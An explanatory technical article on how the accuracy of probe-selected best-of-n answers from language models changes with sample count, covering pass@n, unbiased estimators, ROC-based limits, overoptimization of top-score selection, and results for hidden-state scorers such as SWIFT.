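# How the accuracy of probe-selected answers changes with the number of sampled responses

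## How a probe picks one response from many, and how the result is measured

Probe-based answer selection uses extra computation on each question to get more accurate answers from a language model. The model answers the same question several times. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, estimates how likely each response is to be correct, and the system returns the response with the highest estimate. Running the probe takes little more than one weighted sum per response, so nearly all the extra computation goes into generating the additional responses. Whether they are worth generating depends on how accuracy changes as the number of responses, n, grows.

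### Sampling, hidden states and the probe

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. When T is near 0, almost all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token, and a higher T spreads it more evenly. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives one fixed response per question. Sampling draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so two runs on the same question can differ at one early token and end in different answers.

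On the way to those token scores, the model passes its input through a stack of layers, and at every token each layer produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. In Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, a hidden state holds 5,120 numbers. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe on this model with a recipe simple enough to give in full. They collected about 10,000 of its responses to questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, and had a second language model mark each response right or wrong. For each response they recorded the hidden state h at the last token before the final answer, when the model had finished reasoning but had not yet written its answer down. Then they fitted a logistic regression:

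p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of 5,120 weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1 so that p can be read as a probability. Fitting adjusts w and b to make p high for responses marked right and low for those marked wrong, with a penalty on large weights to keep the probe from memorising its training examples. Xi and colleagues repeated this for every layer, compared the results on validation questions, and kept layer 24.

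To use the probe on a new question, one samples n responses, computes p for each and returns the response with the largest p. This method, called top-score selection, uses only the order of the scores, so a probe whose probabilities are all far too high picks the same responses as a corrected version would. Since σ rises with its input and b is the same for every response, the response with the largest p is also the one with the largest w·h.

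### Accuracy, its ceiling and the gap between them

Greedy accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right when it answers once with greedy decoding. Mean sample accuracy is the average accuracy of a single response sampled at the chosen temperature. Selected accuracy is the accuracy of the responses that top-score selection picks from n samples per question. Pass@n is the share of questions for which at least one of n samples is correct, and it is the upper limit on any selector's accuracy.

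Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, described pass@n as the score of an oracle that already knows which samples pass the tests. A real selector can score far below that. One of their code-writing models solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct on 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%.

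A selector can return a correct response only if the pool contains one. Call the pick rate the share of those questions, the ones with at least one correct sample, on which the selector does return a correct response. Then

selected accuracy = pass@n × pick rate

This holds exactly for every n and every selector. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguished coverage (their word for pass@n) from precision (how often one can identify the correct samples). On mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a coverage of 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000. They tried selecting answers with reward models and by majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. The largest gain in selected accuracy from any of these methods over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Dividing selected accuracy by coverage gives a pick rate that fell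 from 49% to 42%, which offset most of the gain in coverage.

A pick rate is hard to interpret without the rate that chance would give. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four sampled answers per question. On the 39 test questions where the four included both right and wrong answers, it chose a right one 34 times (87%). A random choice would have been right 23 times on average. A selector that used no hidden states, only surface features such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, was right 35 times. The pick rate as defined above would be higher than 87%, because it also counts questions where all four answers are right and any choice succeeds.

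The other common summary is the gap recovered, the part of the distance from a baseline to the ceiling that the selector covers:

gap recovered = (selected accuracy − baseline) / (pass@n − baseline)

Take an invented model with a greedy accuracy of 50%, and use that as the baseline.

| n | pass@n | selected accuracy | pick rate | gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 60% | 86% | 50% |
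| 64 | 90% | 66% | 73% | 40% |

Going from 4 samples to 64 raises the selected accuracy by six points, but the gap recovered drops from 50% to 40% because the ceiling rises by twenty points. Both measures have to be reported, since a reader who saw only the gap recovered would conclude that extra samples hurt, and one who saw only the selected accuracy would miss that most of the new correct responses went unused.

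The gap recovered depends on the choice of baseline. Mean sample accuracy varies with the sampling temperature, unlike greedy accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that for one of their smaller models the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature gives a more varied pool but worse individual samples. A team that raises the temperature to increase pass@n may therefore start from a mean sample accuracy well below greedy accuracy. If that mean is 46% in the invented example, the gap recovered becomes 58% and then 45%, with no change in the selector.

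Greedy accuracy is what a user gets without sampling, so it is the right baseline for deciding whether to sample at all. Mean sample accuracy is what random choice from the pool gives, so it is the right baseline for isolating the probe's contribution. Confusing the two produces odd results. With the greedy baseline, a random selector in this example recovers −20% of the gap at n = 4 and −10% at n = 64, so it seems to improve. At n = 1, the formula gives a gap recovered of 100%, because selected accuracy and pass@1 are equal when there is only one sample.

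### Drawing the whole curve from one pool

One could measure each point of the curve with fresh samples, but that wastes most of them. The usual practice is to generate one pool of N responses per question, score and grade them all, and compute every n up to N from the same pool. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. If c of the N responses are correct, then C(N−c, n) of the C(N, n) possible groups of n contain no correct response, so

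pass@n = 1 − C(N−c, n) / C(N, n)

averaged over questions. Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator with N = 200. The tempting shortcut of taking the observed share of correct samples, p̂ = c/N, and computing 1 − (1 − p̂)^n is biased, and gives values that are too low on average.

Selected accuracy has an estimator of the same kind, which first appeared in an appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), on a question-answering system that searched the web. Sort the N responses from lowest score to highest, and let y_i be 1 if the response in position i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Response i wins a group of n exactly when the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 responses below it. There are C(i−1, n−1) such groups, so

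selected accuracy = sum over i of [C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)] × y_i

Any n of N independent samples are distributed like n new ones, which makes the estimate correct on average for each n. A pool of four responses with one correct, ranked third by the probe (second from the top), shows the arithmetic:

| n | pass@n | selected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
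| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At n = 2 there are six possible pairs. Three contain the correct response, and in two of those it has the higher score.

*WebGPT* used the formula with two reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences. One ranked the answers, and the other, trained on separate data, graded the winners. The predictions matched human judgements well up to n = 64. According to the appendix, they should become too optimistic at large enough n, once selection starts to favour answers that the grading model also overrates. Studies that grade with known correct answers avoid that problem, as long as the grading is sound.

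Tied scores need a small correction, given in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026). If d responses share a score and m responses score lower, the tied group gets the weight [C(m+d, n) − C(m, n)] / C(N, n), multiplied by the share of the group that is correct. When all N responses tie, this reduces to mean sample accuracy at every n.

### How far to trust the right-hand end

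These curves are least reliable when n is close to N. A pool of 64 responses can be split into sixteen separate groups of four but contains only one group of 64. As n grows, the formula concentrates the weight on the top few positions. At n = N, all the weight is on one response, so each question contributes a single yes or no. For a single question, Sarkar and Baichoo bound the variance of the estimate by n/(2eN) + (n/N)² + 1/N, which is small when the pool is much larger than n and useless when n = N. Averaging over questions reduces the error. At n = N, the worst-case standard error from sampling is 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.6 with 1,000. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives the corresponding conditions for pass@n as independent samples and a pool that is reasonably large relative to n.

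A smooth curve can still be imprecise. Estimates from one pool are not independent, and their variance changes with n, as Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out for pass@n in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. A lucky pool can therefore raise the estimates across a whole range of n. The estimator also cannot go beyond n = N. Kazdan and colleagues extend pass@n past that limit by fitting a distribution of success rates across questions and extrapolating. This works because pass@n depends only on those rates, but selected accuracy also depends on whether the rare top-scoring responses are correct, and a small pool may not contain any of them.

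In *The geometry of AI validation*, Fitas (2026) calculated which accuracies at n = 100 were compatible with the average accuracies at n = 1 to 8, using programs from an 8-billion-parameter model scored by generated unit tests. The compatible values ranged from 0.186 to 0.992, and the true value was 0.715. The two extremes are artificial constructions, and Fitas does not claim that they are typical, but they show that accuracy at large n cannot be inferred from accuracy at small n without further assumptions. Errors confined to the top 1/n of the score distribution can determine accuracy at n samples while barely affecting it at much smaller sample counts.

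Sarkar and Baichoo examine how many responses it takes to guarantee a whole curve. People choose n after looking at the curve, so error bars that are valid for each point separately aren't guaranteed to hold at the n they choose. Sarkar and Baichoo therefore require a band that contains all the points at once with 95% probability. An ordinary bootstrap band, built by resampling the pool, missed the true curve in 58 of 925 runs, or 6.3%, a fairly mild failure against the intended 5%. For 100 questions and every n up to 64, 6,400 responses are enough for an unbiased estimate of each point. Guaranteeing the whole curve to within 1/32, about three percentage points, takes 192,000 responses with a standard fixed design.

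Their cheaper design uses the fact that a benchmark is a fixed list of questions. At n = 64, about three quarters of the variance in whether a selected answer is correct comes from differences between questions, and these differences need not add to the error of an audit that visits every question equally often. The audit runs selection twice per question on fresh samples to measure the remaining noise as it goes. If A and B are the two outcomes (1 or 0) and the success probability is q, then (A − B)² averages 2q(1 − q), exactly twice the variance within that question. The audit also stops drawing long runs of samples once the large-n points are settled. On 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, it needed 79,133 responses and cost $1.91 instead of $4.61. But with a looser band of 1/16, the design did worse than its competitors on all 185 stored pools.

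In that MMLU-Pro study, pass@n rose from 0.736 at n = 1 to 0.960 at n = 64, while selected accuracy rose from 0.736 to 0.767 and majority voting reached 0.787. The score was the model's own average log-probability rather than a probe's output, but the method uses only the order of the scores, so it would apply unchanged to a probe. The guarantee covers only the listed questions, not new ones. Across the stored pools, which reward models and other verifiers had scored, the median curve came within 1/32 of its best value by n = 10. Beyond that, a curve that is still climbing often differs from a flat one by only a few points, and a pool of ordinary size may be too small to detect the difference.

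### Calibration, ranking and three views of the curve

A probe can be good in ways that don't affect which response it selects. It is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the responses it scores at 0.7 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups responses into bins by score, usually ten, and averages each bin's gap between mean score and share correct, weighted by bin size. Pooled AUROC measures ranking as the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random wrong one when all questions are mixed together, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within-question AUROC compares only responses to the same question.

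A probe can predict success well across questions and still be unable to rank responses to the same question. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a linear probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt and predicts with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the model's first attempt will pass the tests. But every sample for a given prompt starts from that same hidden state and so gets the same score. The probe's AUROC within a question is therefore 0.5, and selecting by its score is the same as picking a response at random, however large n is. This would be true even if the probe were perfectly calibrated and gave each question its true success rate. Top-score selection depends on within-question ranking and, as n grows, increasingly on local precision at the highest scores, meaning the share of responses there that are correct.

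Researchers hold three views on how selected accuracy changes as the number of samples grows. The first is that it keeps rising. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that a scorer made only of linear layers outperforms far larger reward models and scales well. The second is that accuracy levels off near that of majority voting. Xi and colleagues found this in pools of 32 samples, and they attribute it to the probe mostly recognising which questions the model knows. The third is that accuracy eventually falls, because picking the highest score from a large enough pool favours responses that an imperfect scorer has overrated. *WebGPT* warned about this effect, called overoptimization, for reward models.

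## What picking the top score does as the number of samples grows

The model's success rate on a question and the distributions of the probe's scores over correct and wrong responses determine how often the top-scoring of n responses is correct, for every n. As n grows, this accuracy can rise with one probe and fall with another that has the same AUROC.

### The formula for one question

Let p be the chance that a sampled response is correct. Scores have distribution G_c over correct responses and G_w over wrong ones, with densities g_c and g_w. The chance that a random response scores below y is then H(y) = p G_c(y) + (1 − p) G_w(y). We assume that the n responses are independent and no two scores tie.

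Take any one of the n responses. The density for its being correct with score y is p·g_c(y). It wins if the other n − 1 responses all score below y, which happens with probability H(y)^(n−1). Any of the n responses could be the winner, so

selected accuracy = n·p·∫ g_c(y)·H(y)^(n−1) dy = n·p·E[H(Y)^(n−1)]

where Y is the score of a random correct response. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula, along with a version for tied scores. At n = 1 it gives p, as it should. The estimator that draws the whole curve from one pool does the same calculation with counts of actual responses in place of H.

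The large-n behaviour is easier to see in terms of local precision, which at score y is

η(y) = p·g_c(y) / (p·g_c(y) + (1 − p)·g_w(y))

Selected accuracy is the average of η at the winning score. For any y below the top of the score range, the chance that all n responses score below y is H(y)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The winning score therefore moves towards the top of the range, and selected accuracy tends to the value that η approaches there. (If η has no limit at the top, there is no ceiling of this kind.)

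In the limit, selected accuracy depends only on the responses with the very highest scores. A probe could rank 99.9% of responses sensibly, and its selected accuracy could still fall to zero if the other 0.1% were wrong answers that scored above all the rest. If the score were instead a calibrated probability of correctness for this particular question, η(y) would equal y, and selected accuracy could never fall as the number of samples grew.

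### Accepting instead of ranking

Unit tests work differently from a ranking probe, and so does a probe with a cutoff. They accept or reject each response, and the system returns a random one of those accepted. Suppose that the selector accepts correct responses at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f. A sample is then both accepted and correct with probability a = pτ, and accepted at all with probability s = pτ + (1 − p)f. If the selector accepts nothing, the system returns nothing, and this counts as a failure. The success rate is the chance that the selector accepts something, times the share of accepted responses that are correct:

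success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

This accuracy never falls as n grows, and it levels off at a/s, the average precision among accepted responses. Stroebl and colleagues earlier described such a ceiling for unit tests that pass wrong programs. Since a/s − p = p(1 − p)(τ − f)/s, the final gain over a random response depends on the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong responses at the single cutoff used. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) reach an equivalent result in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* for a system that keeps sampling until it accepts a response.

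Top-score selection replaces this average precision with the local precision at the top, and Iyengar treats which is larger as an empirical question. The answer differed between two benchmarks scored by the same method, an ensemble of weak verifiers called Weaver. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, choosing the response with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy with 4 to 64 samples, while accept/reject selection with language-model judges gave about 81%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, choosing the highest Weaver score gave only about 43%, while accepting on a single judge's verdict gave 46–49%.

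A cutoff lowers accuracy when samples are few. Iyengar also studied a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. A language model estimated the probability that each patch was right. With one attempt per issue, the agent resolved 32.5% of the issues without a filter. Rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because some of the rejected patches were correct and there was no second attempt to fall back on. Picking the patch with the top score beat every cutoff tested from two attempts up to 16, the largest number in the comparison. This supports ranking at modest n, but the comparison doesn't reach the larger n where the extreme tail of the scores determines which answer is picked.

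### Two probes with the same AUROC

Suppose the model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and two hypothetical probes score its answers. The scores are the raw weighted sums, before the logistic function is applied.

For both probes, the scores of correct and wrong responses are each normally distributed. With the first probe, correct responses have mean 1 and wrong responses have mean 0, both with standard deviation 1. With the second, correct responses have mean 1.275 and standard deviation 1, and wrong responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Both probes have a within-question AUROC of 0.76. The two top-score columns below come from integrating the formula numerically. The last column applies accept/reject selection to the second probe with a cutoff of 1.275, which accepts half of the correct responses and about 20% of the wrong ones.

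| n | pass@n | first probe, top score | second probe, top score | second probe, accept/reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.519 | 0.483 | 0.387 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.700 | 0.501 | 0.518 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.816 | 0.424 | 0.520 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.195 | 0.520 |

The two probes differ in accuracy by less than four points at four samples, and anyone choosing between them would probably call it a tie. At 1,000 samples, one picks a correct response 92% of the time, while the other is less accurate than picking at random.

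The two probes' results diverge because their local precisions differ at high scores. For the first probe, the ratio g_c/g_w is e^(y − 0.5), which grows without bound, so local precision rises from 0.84 at a score of 3 to 0.97 at a score of 5 and tends to 1. For the second, the scores of wrong responses are more spread out, so at high enough scores wrong responses outnumber correct ones. Local precision peaks at about 0.55 near a score of 2.3, then drops to 0.52 at 3 and 0.14 at 5, and tends to 0.

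About 9% of the second probe's responses score above that peak. A set of four samples usually includes none of these, so adding samples mostly raises the top score towards the peak. By 64 samples, about six responses score above the peak, and the top score is usually well past it. Selected accuracy reaches its maximum of 0.51 at around nine or ten samples.

AUROC doesn't show the problem because it averages over all pairs of responses. The second probe scores only about 3 in 10,000 responses above 5, so they barely affect the average, but a pool of several thousand will probably contain one.

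The same bad tail doesn't reduce accuracy in the accept/reject column, because the selector accepts both a wrong response scoring 6 and a correct one scoring 1.5 and is equally likely to return either. The cutoff still matters, since raising it to 3 would lower the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.44.

### Reading the curve off the ROC

The same quantities appear in a familiar picture. Lower a cutoff gradually from the top of the score range and plot the share of correct responses above it, T, against the share of wrong responses above it, F. This is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that for one question the ROC curve and p determine selected accuracy at every n:

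selected accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)·n·∫ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF, for F from 0 to 1

where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)) is the chance that a response falls below the cutoff. This is the earlier formula seen from the other side. It calculates the chance that a wrong response wins and subtracts it from 1, with cutoffs labelled by F instead of by score. For a perfect probe T is 1 everywhere, and the integral reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is pass@n on a single question.

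With two samples, accuracy depends on the probe only through its AUROC. The selector's choice matters only when one sample is correct and the other is wrong, and it then picks the correct one with probability equal to the AUROC. The gain over one sample is therefore p(1 − p)(2·AUROC − 1). This is 11 points for both invented probes, so their accuracies at n = 2 are equal, at 0.41.

As n grows, the integral depends more and more on small values of F, in the bottom-left corner of the plot where only the highest scores remain. If the ROC curve starts from the origin with slope m, selected accuracy tends to

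m·p / (m·p + 1 − p)

The slope of the curve at any cutoff is g_c/g_w at that score, so this is Iyengar's local precision at the top in different notation. If some correct responses outscore every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin and the limit is 1.

By the same formula, the probe needs a steeper slope on harder questions. To be right more than half the time in the limit, it needs a slope above (1 − p)/p, which is 2.3 on a question the model gets right 30% of the time and 99 on one it gets right 1% of the time. If the probe's top scores are ten times as common among correct responses as among wrong ones, its accuracy approaches about 81% on the first question and 9% on the second.

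Dorner and colleagues also show that selected accuracy never decreases with n if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. Equivalently, higher scores never have lower local precision. The first probe's curve is concave, but the second probe's curve starts flat at the origin, steepens and then bends over. On a question with clear right and wrong answers, overoptimization of top-score selection therefore requires a dent in the ROC curve, a stretch where it gets steeper. Even a tiny dent can matter if it is near the origin.

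Their other main comparison is with rejection sampling, which draws responses one at a time and returns the first to score above a cutoff. It needs 1/s samples on average and has accuracy a/s, so using more samples means raising the cutoff. Dorner and colleagues show that, on any question with a concave ROC curve, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as top-score selection for the same average number of samples, and that the two methods converge to the same limit. For the first invented probe, rejection sampling reaches about 0.58, 0.85 and 0.93 with an average of 4, 64 and 1,000 samples, which is roughly six, three and one percentage points higher than top-score selection. With a fixed pool of four, top-score selection has to return one of the four even when none is good. Rejection sampling can keep drawing in that case, and at other times it stops after one sample.

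Its practical drawbacks are that the number of samples varies from question to question and that drawing them one at a time is slower than generating them in parallel. But the result is a useful check on how much a better selection rule could add. With a given probe and a concave curve, both rules have the same upper limit on accuracy, and only a better ranking of the top-scoring samples would raise it.

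### Why results at small n do not settle large n

The two invented probes looked alike at n = 4, and Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen at any sample count. For any probe whose selected accuracy tends to a limit below 1, and for any n, there are two other probes whose selected accuracy is as close as you want to the first probe's at every sample count up to n. As the number of samples grows further, the accuracy of one tends to 0 and that of the other tends to 1.

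Rescoring the highest-scoring fraction δ of wrong responses so that they outrank every correct response changes selected accuracy at n samples by at most (1 − p)·n·δ. With p = 0.3, n = 64 and δ = 1 in 10,000, the change is less than half a percentage point, too small to detect in most experiments. But with 100,000 samples, a pool contains about seven of these responses on average, so the selected answer is almost always wrong.

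If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy can't fall below what has already been measured, but it could still level off immediately or keep rising to 1. Confirming that the curve is concave in the relevant corner requires observing responses from that corner, which takes many samples.

These are worst cases, and real probes may well behave more regularly. Dorner and colleagues tested the theory on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and on MATH500. They used Qwen3 and Llama language models as scorers instead of probes that read hidden states. The models reasoned about each answer and then graded it from 0 to 10. In the main runs, the researchers averaged five grades per answer to get finer distinctions than a single whole-number grade allows.

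For a few individual questions, they sampled and scored 1,000 responses, estimated each ROC curve and used it to predict accuracy. The predictions closely matched simulated selection, with errors below one percentage point even where one scorer's curve was partly non-concave. Because the same 1,000 responses supplied both the curve and the simulation, this mainly checks that the formula describes selection correctly, not that it predicts results on new data. On one GSM8K question, with answers from the small Qwen3-1.7B model, several scorers gave almost identical accuracy up to three samples but differed with more.

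They then ran both selection methods on the full test sets, with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as scorers. On both benchmarks, rejection sampling was more accurate at low sample counts and top-score selection caught up as the count grew, although the proofs cover only single questions. On GSM8K, the two scorers gave the same accuracy with few samples but noticeably different accuracy with more. This second pattern, which they report only for GSM8K, shows that small-n results can be misleading with real scorers, but not how often they are.

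Iyengar had the same difficulty with forecasting. On 492 SWE-bench Verified issues, he estimated the score distributions from two to six attempts per issue and used the top-score formula to predict results for up to 16. The average error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a plain power law fitted to the early part of the curve, which needs no model of the scores. When he replaced the observed tails of the score distribution with normal ones, an over-prediction of 5 points became an under-prediction of 7. The formula is exact if the samples are independent, but its forecasts depend heavily on the estimated tail. The invented probes above have normal tails by assumption, so their exact figures at n = 1,000 shouldn't be taken as typical.

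### Short answers scored as text

So far the scores have been continuous. Suppose instead that a probe reads only the question and a short final answer, without the reasoning that led to it. Every response ending in "Paris" then gets the same score, and all of them are right or all of them are wrong. The formula for ties covers this case. Group the responses by score and number the groups from lowest to highest. Let R_b be the share of responses in group b or below, and let q_b be the share of group b that is correct. Then

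selected accuracy = sum over b of (R_b^n − R_(b−1)^n) × q_b

The bracket is the probability that b is the highest-scoring group in the pool. As n grows, it approaches 1 for the highest-scoring group the model can produce and 0 for every other group. If each distinct answer has its own score, q_b for that top group is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and accuracy on the question approaches the same value.

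On an invented question A, the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time, a wrong answer with a lower probe score 35% of the time, and a wrong answer with a higher probe score 5% of the time. With n samples, selected accuracy is 0.95^n − 0.35^n. On a second invented question, B, the model gives the correct answer only 5% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 95%, but the probe scores the correct answer higher. Selected accuracy is then 1 − 0.95^n.

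| n | question A | question B | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Accuracy on question A rises at first, because the correct answer scores higher than the more common of the two wrong answers. It then falls sharply as the rarer wrong answer, which scores higher still, starts to appear in most pools. Accuracy on question B keeps rising, and the average across the two questions hardly changes after four samples.

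Majority voting with a large pool would get question A right and question B wrong, so it also averages 50%. The probe would get A wrong and B right, but someone who saw only the averages might conclude that it had learned to imitate the vote. Reporting accuracy for each question, or at least counting the questions that changed from right to wrong between two values of n, would reveal the difference.

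Whether an answer is reachable depends on the number of samples. An answer that the model gives once in 1,000 samples on average appears in about 6% of pools of 64 and 63% of pools of 1,000. A high-scoring wrong answer this rare therefore does little harm to accuracy at n = 64 but a great deal at n = 1,000.

A probe that reads hidden states after a long chain of reasoning, like the one Xi and colleagues trained, can give different scores to two responses with the same final answer. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many possible texts and one of them must rank highest, so the all-or-nothing limit still applies in principle. But there are so many possible texts that no real pool comes close to that limit. For such a probe, local precision among the high scores actually sampled is a more useful guide.

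### What averaging over questions hides

A benchmark's curve is the average of many single-question curves, which differs from the curve you get by putting average values into the formula. Iyengar gives an example for pass@n. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem had a success rate of 27%, pass@10 would be 96%. The actual pass@10 is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Selected accuracy can't exceed pass@n, so forecasting it from average values in the same way would give accuracies that no probe could reach.

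The spread of difficulty also limits the gain at small n. With two samples, a question with success rate p contributes a gain of p(1 − p)(2·AUROC − 1), which is largest at p = 0.5 and disappears when the model is always right or always wrong. If the within-question AUROC is 0.75 and every question has a success rate of 50%, a second sample adds 12.5 points. If half the questions have a rate of 5% and half 95%, the average accuracy is the same, but a second sample adds only 2.4 points. Two groups could therefore test equally good probes on benchmarks with identical greedy accuracy and get gains that differ by a factor of five.

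Pooling all the questions before fitting score distributions introduces an error of its own. On SWE-bench Verified, an issue's average patch score correlated at 0.59 with how often the agent solved that issue, so some of the scorer's apparent skill at separating right from wrong patches came from scoring patches higher on easier issues. Iyengar measured an AUROC of 0.79 with all issues pooled and 0.75 within issues. Allowing each issue its own shift in scores reduced the average forecasting error for top-score selection from 4.5 points to 3.3. The difference between the two AUROCs is small here, and 0.75 is still far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the difference could be larger for other scorers.

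If every question had a concave ROC curve, accuracy on each question would rise or stay level as the number of samples grew, and so would the average across the benchmark. If the average falls by more than noise could explain, then on some questions the very highest scores must be less reliable than those a little lower down. A flat or rising average doesn't rule this out, because gains on other questions can offset the losses.

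These predictions assume independent samples. Iyengar warns that duplicated or nearly duplicated answers may bias them, especially at large n. If a model keeps producing slight variations on the same few solutions, a pool of 1,000 samples contains far fewer than 1,000 separate attempts, and the real accuracy will match the theoretical prediction for a smaller n.

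## The case that probes turn extra samples into accuracy

Researchers who expect selected accuracy to keep rising as samples are added argue that a model's hidden states carry information about correctness that its written response does not show. For example, a careful derivation and a lucky guess can end in the same words even though the hidden states behind them differ. On this view, a small probe can extract that information with very little compute. Each extra sample gives the model another chance to produce a correct response, which the probe then only needs to identify.

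In an early test, reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2024) had a probe choose among 30 sampled answers to each question. They concluded that a model can encode the correct answer internally while consistently generating a wrong one. Because they used a single pool size, their results don't show how accuracy changes with the number of samples. Later groups built scorers specifically for selection, and most measured accuracy at more than one sample count.

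### SWIFT: a linear score for every token

The main evidence that accuracy rises with more samples comes from SWIFT, a scorer that Guo and colleagues built (called ELHSR in an earlier version of their work). They first checked whether a linear classifier could separate right from wrong solutions. For 3,000 MATH problems, they averaged the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over all of a solution's tokens, compressed the average to 50 numbers and fitted the classifier. On held-out problems it was right about 80% of the time, whichever layer they used. Since the test mixed easy and hard problems, it couldn't show that the classifier would choose well among responses to the same problem.

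SWIFT scores every token instead of a single average. For token t, it joins the hidden states from all layers into one long list h_t and computes two linear functions of it:

r_t = w_r·h_t + b_r and g_t = σ(w_g·h_t + b_g)

Here r_t is the token's score, and g_t is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how much the token counts. The score of the whole response is the weighted average

R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

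Suppose three tokens have scores of 0.2, −0.1 and 4, and gates of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. A plain average of the scores would be about 1.4, but R is about 3.6 because nearly all the weight is on the third token. In the examples Guo and colleagues print, the largest contributions come from numbers, mathematical symbols, the word "boxed" that introduces the final answer, and the token that ends the response. That pattern fits a probe that checks the result, but also one that relies partly on surface cues.

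The gates make SWIFT slightly non-linear. Without them, R would be an ordinary average of linear scores, which is the same as the linear score of the average hidden state. Removing the gates lowered SWIFT's accuracy on MATH from 57.5% to 54.8%, averaged over three models and three sample counts. A single sample averaged 45.7%, so a strictly linear probe still achieves about three quarters of SWIFT's gain over a single sample.

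For Llama-3.1-8B, each h_t contains 33 hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and the two sets of weights total about 270,000 parameters. The reward models Guo and colleagues used for comparison have 6.7 to 13 billion parameters. They trained a separate SWIFT for each model and dataset, on 6,000 questions with eight responses each, labelled by whether the final answer was right. They tested each one on 500 other questions, with responses sampled at temperature 1.0.

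The table gives results in percent for Imbue Code Comprehension, in which the model picks an answer to a question about code, and for three sets of mathematics problems. AQuA-RAT consists of algebra word problems with five answer options. Guo and colleagues do not report pass@n, so the exact gap recovered is unknown. Because pass@n cannot exceed 100%, the last column gives a minimum at n = 64, which is the gain over one sample divided by the distance from one-sample accuracy to 100%.

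| Dataset and model | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | gap recovered, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbue, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.6 | 74.0 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 71% |
| Imbue, Ministral-8B | 54.4 | 74.6 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 68% |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 49.8 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 24% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 55.4 | 59.4 | 62.6 | 29% |
| MATH, Ministral-8B | 51.0 | 57.8 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 24% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 53.0 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 74% |
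| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 52% |
| GSM8K, Ministral-8B | 79.6 | 89.8 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 68% |
| AQuA-RAT, Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 61.0 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 50% |
| AQuA-RAT, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 50% |
| AQuA-RAT, Ministral-8B | 56.6 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 78.0 | 49% |

The Imbue results are the strongest support for this view. SWIFT closed at least two thirds of the gap between single-sample accuracy and the highest accuracy possible from the sampled responses, whatever that maximum was. On MATH, the same lower bound is too low to show much. Without pass@64, the share of problems with at least one correct response among 64 samples, we can't tell whether SWIFT overlooked correct responses or the pools contained none.

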